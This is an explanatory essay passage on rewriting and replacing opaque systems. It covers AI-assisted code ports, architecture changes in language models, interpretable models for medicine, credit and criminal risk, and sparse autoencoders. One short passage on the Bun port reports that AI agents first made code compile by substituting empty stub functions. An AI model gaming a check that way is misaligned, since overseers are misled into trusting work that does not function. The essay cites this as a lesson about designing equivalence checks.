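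The whole process took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the new code worked at that point, and the agents spent most of the remaining time making it compile and pass the tests. The tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, could run unchanged on the new version because they are written in TypeScript, not Zig. Willison (2026) credits them with letting the agents automate much of the port.

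By early July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always ran an instruction inside a debugging check, but Rust removed the instruction from the release version along with the check. In another case, an AI agent had left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. All the tests had passed before Sumner adopted the new code, so the faults must have been in behaviour that the tests didn't cover.

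The new version also fixed 128 bugs. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609.

The eleven days don't include the time needed to reach a stable release. Bun (2026) announced the first one on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner adopted the Rust code on 14 May. Piirainen lists a series of missed release dates, beginning with 7 July, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, and says that users had not waited so long for a stable release since 2022. The release also contained many new features, so the port may not account for all of the delay. The wait was still far shorter than the three and a half years that Netscape's users waited.

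Ladybird, an independent web browser, is moving from C++ to Rust piece by piece. Its founder began with the part that translates JavaScript into simpler instructions called bytecode, because it was fairly self-contained and already had extensive tests. Kling (2026) reports in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, instead of the several months it would have taken by hand. Kling directed the AI through hundreds of small requests and required the new code to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old, which it did on more than 65,000 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side, much like the double-running stage in the library example, and found no differences. Ladybird (2026) then made the Rust version the default.

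Ladybird's clean record doesn't prove that its stricter check worked better than Bun's tests, because even at Bun's rate of about one known fault per 28,000 lines of old code, a port the size of Ladybird's would have only about one. The kinds of fault are better evidence than the number. An ordinary test catches only what its author decided to check, so a direct comparison of outputs can catch differences that tests miss, provided the relevant input comes up.

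### When a rewrite is cheap

An equivalence check lets a team rewrite software with little effort because it replaces most of the line-by-line review needed to find out whether the new code is right. Heumann's project is the clearest evidence, since the same team saw the results with and without one. The check also has to be hard to pass with code that doesn't work. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the agents at first replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compiled.

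TechSpot expects the same approach to work wherever people can compare old and new outputs, including overnight processing at banks. That may be optimistic for a system whose behaviour nobody has fully recorded, and Gartner forecasts that most attempts to leave mainframes will fail. An AI agent can also write characterization tests, but somebody still has to choose inputs that trigger the rare cases.

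Passing an equivalence check doesn't make a program easier to understand. Kling says that the new Ladybird code deliberately imitates the C++ and will need simplifying later. Sumner says that anyone who understood the old Bun code will understand the new, which also means that any confusing parts of the old design will still be confusing. Lewis, the hobbyist who worked on *Snowboard Kids 2*, wanted more than matching bytes and tried to write code that a programmer of the period might have written, which no automatic test can fully judge. Heumann's agents had the opposite problem in their first month, producing readable code that did not describe the game.

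## Where the comparison between software and trained networks holds and where it fails

Experience with software rewrites is a guide to replacing neural networks only if the two jobs fail for the same reasons. Much of the comparison holds, but the biggest problem with a software rewrite is losing the knowledge that programmers wrote into the old code, and that mostly doesn't happen when a developer trains a new model.

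### Matching the parts

Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* compares training to compiling. The training data and the architecture are the source code, and the weights are the compiled program. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* also treats the weights as a compiled program but compares the architecture to the processor that runs it. When deciding whether to replace an architecture, it is more useful to think of the new one as a new compiler. A developer gives it the same training data and gets different weights that should do the same job.

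| Software | Trained network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data and recipe | The data contain examples of good output but no method for producing it |
| Compiler | Architecture | A correct compiler keeps a program's meaning, but a new architecture can change a model's behaviour |
| Compiled program | Weights | Repeating the same training can give different weights |
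| Variables in memory | Features in the hidden state | Several features may share the same neurons |
| Test suite | Evaluations | Developers judge a model by its average score and don't expect it to pass every case |

The comparison is weakest for source code. Programmers can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading its training data. Olah notes in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training turns a goal directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. Retrofitting a network means trying to write that missing source code from the finished weights, so it is more like decompiling a game than tidying code that programmers can already read. Replacing the network means changing the compiler in the hope that its output will be readable.

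### Which causes of failure carry over

Lost fixes have a counterpart in questions that an old model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these negative flips and measure them as a share of the old model's correct answers:

*negative flip rate = P(new model wrong, given old model right)*

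Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models such as Qwen and Llama. On a set of programming problems, each older model answered between 43 and 125 correctly, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of those. One problem was to count the collisions when *n* cars drive towards *n* others and each car meets every car coming the other way. Qwen2.5 correctly answered *n* × *n*, but Qwen3 answered *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of pairs within a single group. Some of the new failures are probably luck, on problems that either model might get right or wrong, but Sheng and Lu found that the older model's low confidence didn't fully explain them.

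Users can therefore lose correct answers in an update that improves the average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 at judging search results, but got wrong 5.7 percent of the judgements that the older model had got right. The software problem of losing fixes in a rewrite does apply to trained networks, but it also occurs in their ordinary updates. A new architecture would add to the problem, though neither study measured by how much.

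Transparent alternatives to trained networks face almost the same problem as software rewrites, because the system they are meant to replace keeps improving. Ordinary models get better while researchers develop an alternative, just as engineers may keep tuning an old storage service while others design its successor.

A late payoff is less of a problem for trained networks than for software. Netscape couldn't ship an unfinished browser, but researchers can train a small model with a new design and measure it long before anyone pays for a large one. A company can also keep selling its ordinary models in the meantime, as Microsoft did with Word. But results from small models may not hold for large ones, so they could make planners too optimistic.

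Full attention, the ordinary kind, compares each position in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the work. For its MiniMax-Text-01 model, the Chinese company MiniMax mixed full attention with a kind that needs less computation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that this hybrid appeared to match full attention on four standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at problems that require several steps of reasoning. The company devised tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun, who led the pretraining of a later model, M2, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that even then nobody knew whether those tests would predict real performance at a still larger scale. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2.

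MiniMax had also tried to reduce computation in M2 by limiting attention in parts of the model to a window of nearby text. This version scored 85.6 on a general-knowledge test, against 85.5 with full attention. On a retrieval test, both versions scored 99 with texts of 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the windowed version scored 72 and the full-attention version 90. A team that had tested only shorter texts would have missed this difference. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) found a similar pattern in image-recognition models. Replacing every attention layer did not reduce accuracy in the smallest model, but the loss of accuracy grew with model size.

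MiniMax's return to full attention was temporary. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each position attends to 16 selected blocks of 128 tokens. In a model with 109 billion parameters, it performed about as well as full attention, and MiniMax released its M3 model with the new design. The early optimists were right that attention could work with less computation, but wrong about which design would succeed and when.

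Replacing a trained network can introduce new faults, as rewriting software can. Sun says that MiniMax had serious problems with numerical precision during later training of its M1 model, and traced them by going back to analyse the model's attention, a form that needs less computation. Users may also have adapted their work to the old model. Instructions that worked well with it resemble the workarounds people develop for old software. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* compared two sets of instructions and found that, for nearly every model family, changing the model led to many more lost answers with one set than with the other.

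### Developers already start again

The comparison fails most clearly because a software rewrite can discard knowledge that a change of architecture preserves. Much of what Netscape's programmers had learned existed only in the old code. AI developers keep most of what they have learned in training data, recipes and evaluations, which remain usable when the architecture changes. They routinely discard the weights, which nobody wrote by hand. MiniMax changed the attention design of its previous models for M2, which it pretrained on 29.2 trillion tokens, then changed the design again for M3. If a company is going to train a new model anyway, the only drawbacks of a transparent architecture are any added training cost and any loss in model quality.

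Defenders of ordinary architectures can reply that developers inherit more than data, including training recipes tuned over years for ordinary transformers. Sun reports that architectures respond so differently to different data and optimizers that an experiment on last month's data could give the opposite result today. A new design that loses its first comparison may just need the same tuning, but someone would have to fund that work.

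Existing chips and software also work best with the ordinary design. Graphics processors are fastest at large, regular blocks of multiplication. According to Sun, many designs that reduce the computation needed for attention leave the processors idle while data arrives from memory. MiniMax also had to work out how to use such designs with standard time-saving methods, such as reusing earlier work when many requests begin with the same text. Lai and colleagues stayed close to standard attention to reuse existing software and hardware, but still wrote their own code for the processors. With a million tokens of text, their design needs 28.4 times less computation for attention, but the measured speed-up was 14.2 times for reading the text and 7.6 times for writing the answer.

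The last inherited part is the behaviour developers build after pretraining. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* attributes most of M2's practical ability to this stage, in which the model practises tasks such as fixing real software and is rewarded for passing tests. The tasks and tests would work with another architecture, but the precision problems in M1 suggest that training might go less smoothly. The windowed version of M2 also fell further behind on long texts after the first part of this stage.

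The reply shows that changing an architecture costs more than routine retraining, but developers can still do it, since MiniMax changed its mind twice within a few generations. MiniMax had a commercial reason to keep trying, because cheaper attention saves money on every long text. None of its designs was meant to be easier to understand. A transparent design that costs more to train and run would need the same engineering work without expected savings to pay for it.

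### Replacing a network piece by piece

In the library example, the rest of the program sent the fines function a loan and got back an amount. A transformer layer has a boundary too, since it reads the hidden state and adds to it. But all the layers share that hidden state, as if every function in the library's program could read and change the same variables. Training also adjusts all the layers together. *Software 2.0* counts this as an advantage, because training can tune two connected modules as a whole. The disadvantage is that a later layer may come to depend on any detail of an earlier layer's output, including ones nobody knows about.

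*Reaching Every Position Without Searching* (2026) describes an attempt to gradually replace attention in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers. The experimenters replaced attention in some layers with a sparse wiring pattern, froze the rest of the model, and trained the new parts for 2,000 steps. As a control, they trained the same layers in the same way but kept their attention. They measured error in bits per character.

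With two layers replaced, the new version was only 0.038 worse than the control. The gap grew to 0.136 and then 0.226 with more layers replaced, because the control gained far more from having additional layers to train. The control improved from 3.67 to 3.10, while the new version stayed between 3.69 and 3.84. The new layers didn't break the model, which stayed slightly better than the untouched original with up to eight layers replaced.

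MiniMax had more computing power but failed to fit windowed attention into a trained model, even after training it on hundreds of billions to trillions more tokens. Sun explains that some attention heads, like the one that copies "Sally" in the earlier example, learn early in pretraining to fetch information from anywhere in a text, and that later training hardly changes them. Engineers could leave those heads unchanged if they could identify them, but Sun considers it nearly impossible to find them all.

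Other changes have gone smoothly. *HiSA* (2026) converted a trained model with 135 million parameters to a design that skips most of the arithmetic in attention's comparisons. The conversion changed no weights, and the loss rose only from 2.906 to 2.937. After further training on 1.35 billion tokens, the converted model reached a loss of 2.836, compared with 2.838 for the original after the same extra training. The converted model computed only 29 percent of the products that attention normally requires.

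Lai and colleagues also report converting trained models with almost no loss. Their method resembles the stage at which the library ran its old and new fines functions side by side. The model keeps using full attention while the component that will choose the blocks is trained to imitate it. The new component then takes over.

In both successful cases, the new part closely matched the old one before it took over completely. The windowed design cut off distant text whether or not a head used it. Gradual replacement therefore looks harder for transparent designs, because a component that computes in a more readable way may not match the old one closely.

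Even clean boundaries between layers wouldn't be enough to make a network readable. Olah argues that programmers can understand, with difficulty, a program written as one giant function, but that it would be much harder to understand if its memory didn't divide into variables with coherent meanings.

### What it can mean to preserve behaviour

Refactoring must leave a program's behaviour unchanged. In *ReLESS*, Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian ask what this rule could mean for a system that learns, and they consider the training algorithm and the trained model separately.

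Engineers can make a training algorithm repeatable by controlling its randomness. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kept the output the same but raised one model's training time from about 7 hours to 15. Programmers can also speed up the training code without changing the weights it produces, which is refactoring in the strict sense. When the weights do change, Jia and colleagues would accept the new model if its loss of accuracy stays within a threshold that depends on the application. They propose combining accuracy, speed, robustness and interpretability in a single score and letting users decide how much each one counts.

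A score that combines speed and accuracy can help a team decide whether a change was worth making. It is a poor measure of whether behaviour stayed the same, because a gain in speed can make up for lost accuracy. Equal accuracy doesn't show that behaviour stayed the same either. Two models that each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly may fail on entirely different ones, and would then disagree on 20 questions.

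Jia and colleagues' own trial had mixed results. On handwritten digits, splitting a network into modules barely changed its accuracy (94.91 to 94.90 percent) but raised its running time from 4 seconds to 419. On photographs, accuracy fell from 79 percent to below 50.

Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, wanted to prove safety properties of DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that steers a car from camera images. One such property is that no tiny change to a given image can move the steering more than 10 degrees from the correct angle. Their proof software ran for an average of more than five hours on each of ten properties without proving or disproving any of them.

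They therefore removed some of the network's layers and trained the smaller network to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. They wanted a version whose steering differed from the original's by a mean squared error below 0.01 and whose proofs each took less than three hours. With all but one of the computing layers removed, the software proved all ten properties in seconds, but the error was 0.062. With only two layers removed, the error was 0.003 and each proof took just under three hours. Three of the 16 versions they tried met both conditions.

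The tolerance was fairly loose. The original network's error against recorded steering angles was 0.008, and an acceptable copy could differ from the original by more than that. A small average difference can also include a large difference on a few images. More importantly, the proofs apply only to the new network, so an engineer who wants to rely on them has to install that network in the car. Transparent replacements have the same limitation, because explaining the new model doesn't explain the old one, however similar their scores.

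### How far behind a costly design falls

The moving target can be put into a formula. Suppose the computation used to train frontier models grows *g* times a year from a starting level *C*, so that after *t* years it is *C* × *g*^*t*. A design with compute multiplier *k* gets no more from this budget than an ordinary model would get from one *k* times smaller. If ordinary frontier models had that smaller budget *d* years earlier, then:

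*C* × *g*^(*t* − *d*) = *C* × *g*^*t* ÷ *k*

Cancelling the common terms leaves *g*^*d* = *k*, and taking logarithms gives the delay:

*d* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At that rate, a design that needs ten times as much compute would trail the frontier by about 17 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years).

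| Compute multiplier | Delay if compute grows 4× a year | 5× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.9 years |

The delay grows much more slowly than the computing multiplier, but several assumptions may make it look too short. One is that the computing power used for frontier training keeps growing at a constant rate. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies have been expanding faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power, and that their growth could slow once they use a larger share of it. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If growth in frontier training slowed to that rate, the delay for a multiplier of ten would rise to 2.5 years.

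The multiplier may not stay constant either. If it doubled whenever training compute grew tenfold, a transparent design would fall a further 0.3 years behind every year. The formula also assumes that the transparent design's developer can spend as much as the leading companies. With a tenth of their budget, the developer would trail by another 1.43 years. Finally, the formula assumes that the new design benefits as much as existing ones from improvements in data and training methods, and that models with the same pretraining loss are equally useful.

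If a transparent model needs ten times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model of the same ability, it will stay ten times as expensive to run, because cheaper chips lower both models' costs by the same proportion. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year. At that rate, the transparent model would take nearly six years to become as cheap as the ordinary one is today, and by then the ordinary one would cost a tenth of what it does now. Developers need to measure this extra running cost separately, because the training multiplier doesn't determine it.

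### Three predictions

If the comparison with software holds to this extent, three predictions follow for transparent models:

1. Designs that keep the ordinary transformer's dense arithmetic will have smaller compute multipliers than designs that change it, because they can use existing chips, software and recipes. A sparse design that trained as cheaply as a dense one would count against this.
2. Conversions will lose the least performance when each new part starts out as a close imitation of the old one, and the loss will grow quickly as they replace more of the network.
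3. Compute multipliers measured in small models will be too low for large ones. A design whose multiplier stayed the same or fell as its developers scaled it up would refute this prediction.

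## Medical, credit and criminal-risk models: where transparent replacements work

Hospitals, banks and courts often use models far smaller than those behind chatbots. The input is a table with one row per person and columns such as age, blood pressure or number of earlier arrests. Training rarely takes more than a few days, so a transparent design can need many times more computation and still be practical. Replacing an existing model is also easy, because the institution still has its records and can train the new model on them. The main question is whether the transparent model predicts as well.

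### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One model, made up of if-then rules, included a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in danger.

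The most accurate models were neural networks, which had almost certainly learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma column, but they decided not to try the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers chose logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

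They gave up some accuracy with this choice. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

Caruana and colleagues later tried to get both accuracy and readability from a generalized additive model, using 14,199 of the project's patients and 46 facts about each:

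*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

Each *x*ⱼ is an input such as age, and *f*ⱼ is a learned curve that turns it into a number of risk points. *β*₀ is the baseline score. E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, *p*, which *g* converts into log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). In logistic regression every curve has to be a straight line, but in an additive model it can take any shape. A second version adds terms for pairs of inputs:

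*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The training program first fits a curve for each input, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that improve the predictions. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. People can inspect each pair as a heat map, and one of these maps shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. Gao and colleagues describe explainable boosting machines as a later and more efficient version. These build the same kind of model from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

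Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of five methods on pneumonia deaths and on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

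Random forests and boosted trees combine far more decision trees than a person can read. The additive model with pairs was more accurate than both on the pneumonia data and almost exactly matched boosted trees on the larger problem. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, it was also as accurate as the best of the 1990s neural networks on the pneumonia data.

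### Scoring one patient by hand

The baseline score is −2.197, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. Consider an 86-year-old with a fever above 41.5°C whose other measurements neither raise nor lower the risk. Age adds 0.35 points and the fever adds about 1:

−2.197 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.847

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.847) ≈ 0.30

The model estimates this patient's risk of dying at 30 percent. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age would subtract 0.27 points instead, and the estimate would be 19 percent.

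If asthma subtracted 0.3 points (an invented figure), having it would lower the 86-year-old's risk from 30 to 24 percent. A doctor who saw the asthma term could delete it, which would return the risk to 30 percent, or change it so that asthma adds points. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the model's predictions.

This sum is the whole model, so it is a complete and faithful explanation of the computation. The curves also revealed problems that the 1990s researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

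An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so treating asthma as protective improved a model's score. Finding the problem required someone with enough medical knowledge to read the model and recognize what was wrong.

Readable curves can still mislead people who mistake correlations for causal effects. Some of the curves would change if researchers added or removed a related input. The hospital readmission model also has more than 4,000 terms, too many to read in full. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms by their effect on one patient's predicted risk, and usually fewer than 100 matter for that patient.

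### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use models like these for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A post-hoc explanation, in Rudin's sense, is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Unless the imitation is perfect, in which case nobody needs the black box, some explanations are wrong and users can't tell which ones.

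An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. Courts in the United States use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. It does use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and it does not appear to be linear. ProPublica's model could therefore have given race a weight it doesn't have in COMPAS.

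Rudin also challenges the belief that a readable model must be less accurate. For any set of data, there may be many models that predict about equally well. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set. If *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f*, *L*\* is the error of the best model and *ε* is the extra error someone will accept, the set contains every model for which:

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + *ε*

When data is limited, many models may fit it about equally well. If those models also vary widely, at least one is probably simple. Rudin supports this by observing that very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data. A simple, accurate model is therefore likely but not guaranteed, since even a large set of accurate models could all be complicated.

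Someone also has to find the simple one. Rudin's approach is to search for the model that minimizes:

*share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model*

With *λ* set to 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it corrects at least one percent of the cases. An exhaustive search could take too long to be practical, so Rudin and others have developed algorithms that rule out most candidates without trying them.

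### Three rules against COMPAS

One of these algorithms, CORELS, finds the best short list of rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to produce a list that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The CORELS rule list predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that rule lists from CORELS were right in 66.5 percent of cases on average, and COMPAS in 66.0 percent. The difference is negligible, because these averages come from ten test sets and both methods' results varied by nearly two percentage points from one set to another.

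COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get one percent of them wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also objects that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge might not realize this, though the omission would be obvious in a list of three rules.

The comparison is good evidence that courts don't need a secret, expensive score. It is weaker evidence that transparent models can replace complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time. A readable model also isn't necessarily fair, since both methods wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people.

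In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

### What LIME and SHAP can explain

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders who want accuracy still usually choose boosted trees, often with the kind of post-hoc explanation that Rudin criticizes.

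LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for producing these explanations, change a model's inputs and record how its output responds. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP starts from a baseline case, adds the real inputs one at a time, and measures how much each addition changes the prediction. It then averages that change over every possible order. This method comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

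SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both work as designed. Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone who has missed a payment or has large debts, and one applicant has both problems. SHAP averages over the orders in which the problems could be added. Whichever comes first causes the rejection and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the responsibility. Now suppose LIME makes copies of the applicant's record in which it removes each problem one time in ten. Removing one changes the decision only if the other is also gone, so each gets a weight of 0.1. An applicant who saw only the SHAP result might expect paying off the debt to get them halfway to a loan, but they would still be rejected for the missed payment.

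Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, report that researchers have found systematic disagreements between post-hoc explanation tools on real models. They want designers to build neural networks that are readable from the start. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would put more effort into checking whether a system's outputs are right. They cite a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave users only shallow explanations.

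These critics still see some value in post-hoc tools. Afroogh and colleagues accept that such tools help with debugging. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the mistake.

Defenders can build on this concession, because an explanation can reveal a fault without being right everywhere. Tools such as SHAP also let a lender keep its most accurate model. Baesens and colleagues attribute SHAP's popularity partly to its strong theoretical basis. Rudin shows that a simpler imitation must leave something out, but so does every summary, and many are still useful. The defence is much weaker when a lender has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. The applicant usually has to accept the stated reason, whereas an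 engineer can test a suspected fault by running the model again.

### The accuracy gap since 2018

The case for post-hoc tools is stronger if black boxes are more accurate, and newer benchmarks suggest that they often are. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on many tables and ranks them by Elo score, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win about 91 percent of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In one of *TabArena*'s original rankings, explainable boosting machines scored 1,292 and the leader, a neural network, scored 1,569.

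Since then, pretrained tabular models have moved well ahead. These neural networks train on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table with known outcomes for some rows, the model predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's results for 99 methods on 51 tables, as of October 2026. The win rates below follow from the Elo scores. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each table, on average.

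| Method | Elo | Expected wins against explainable boosting | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 98% | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 97% | 8% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 70% | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | n/a | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

Readable models are slightly less accurate than boosted trees, which were the standard when Rudin wrote. They trail the newest pretrained models by much more. People who rewrite old software face the same problem, because the system they have to match keeps changing. The Rashomon argument also becomes weaker, because when the best model's error *L*\* falls and the tolerance *ε* stays the same, fewer simple models qualify.

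Rudin's reply to benchmarks of this kind is that they compare methods on fixed tables, while in practice analysts can use what they learn from a readable model to correct the data and train again. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most one percent, but correcting the data improved it significantly. That is a real advantage, though analysts can also correct data for a pretrained model, and no benchmark here measures how much more a readable model helps them.

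A simple model can also do just as well on some datasets even if its average is lower. In Baesens and colleagues' tests on 14 sets of loans, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.715, CatBoost 0.750 and the pretrained model TabPFN-3 0.764. If each pair contained one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, TabPFN-3 would therefore rank about five more pairs in every hundred correctly than logistic regression would. Its lead over an additive model would probably be smaller, since explainable boosting machines usually beat linear models, but Baesens and colleagues didn't test one.

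However, TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression's average error was 0.08 points. A bank that relied on the uncorrected predictions could set aside too little money for losses. Standard methods can correct this bias if someone checks for it.

Rudin proposes that organizations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The newer results make that proposal more useful. A hospital or bank could see how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model on its own data, and decide whether a few more correct predictions are worth being unable to find another misleading rule like the one about asthma.

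### Pixels and words

Additive models work on patient records because people have already described each patient in meaningful quantities such as age and temperature. A model receives a photograph as the brightness of thousands of pixels. For a black-and-white picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high, an additive model would have 10,000 curves, each showing how one pixel affects the answer. Anyone could read a single curve, but they would learn almost nothing from it about whether the picture shows a bird, which might be anywhere in the frame. Rudin agrees that the number of pixels a model uses doesn't measure how readable it is.

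A word's meaning depends on its context and order. A model that adds up one score per word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same total. Pairwise terms could help if they recorded order, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, and many sentences depend on more than two words. Gao and colleagues concluded that additive models were insufficient for complex language tasks.

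For images, Rudin and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out typical parts of pictures itself, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow. The network classifies a new picture by adding up how closely the picture's parts resemble these examples. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. People can read the final sum, but an ordinary neural network still calculates each resemblance, so they may not know whether it matched a throat by colour, shape or something in the background. Language models trained with named concepts, such as Steerling-8B, have the same problem.

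## Explaining language models after training with sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Additive models don't work for language, so most researchers who want to know how a language model works try to explain an ordinary transformer after training. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into a list of features. A related method, circuit tracing, follows how features affect one another as the model produces an answer. Anthropic applied it to one of its commercial models in 2025. The main doubt about both methods is whether their explanations are faithful to the model, because a feature can have a convincing label without being something the model uses.

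### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few features. It has many more features to choose from than the hidden state has numbers, often 32 times as many. The top-k version processes each hidden state *x* in four steps:

1. It encodes *x* by multiplying it by a matrix *E* and adding a list of constants *b*, which gives every feature a score.
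2. It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero: *z* = TopK(*Ex* + *b*).
3. It decodes the result. Every feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The autoencoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds everything up, along with another list of constants: *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*. The columns of *D* are the directions.
4. During training, a program measures the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. It then adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* slightly to reduce this error.

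Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "French text" with direction (1, 0), "mentions a dog" with direction (0, 1), and "recipe" with direction (0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same numbers as the directions, the constants are zero, and *k* is one. For the hidden state (1.3, 1.6), the scores are:

- French text: 1.3 × 1 + 1.6 × 0 = 1.3
- mentions a dog: 1.3 × 0 + 1.6 × 1 = 1.6
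- recipe: 1.3 × 0.8 + 1.6 × 0.6 = 2.0

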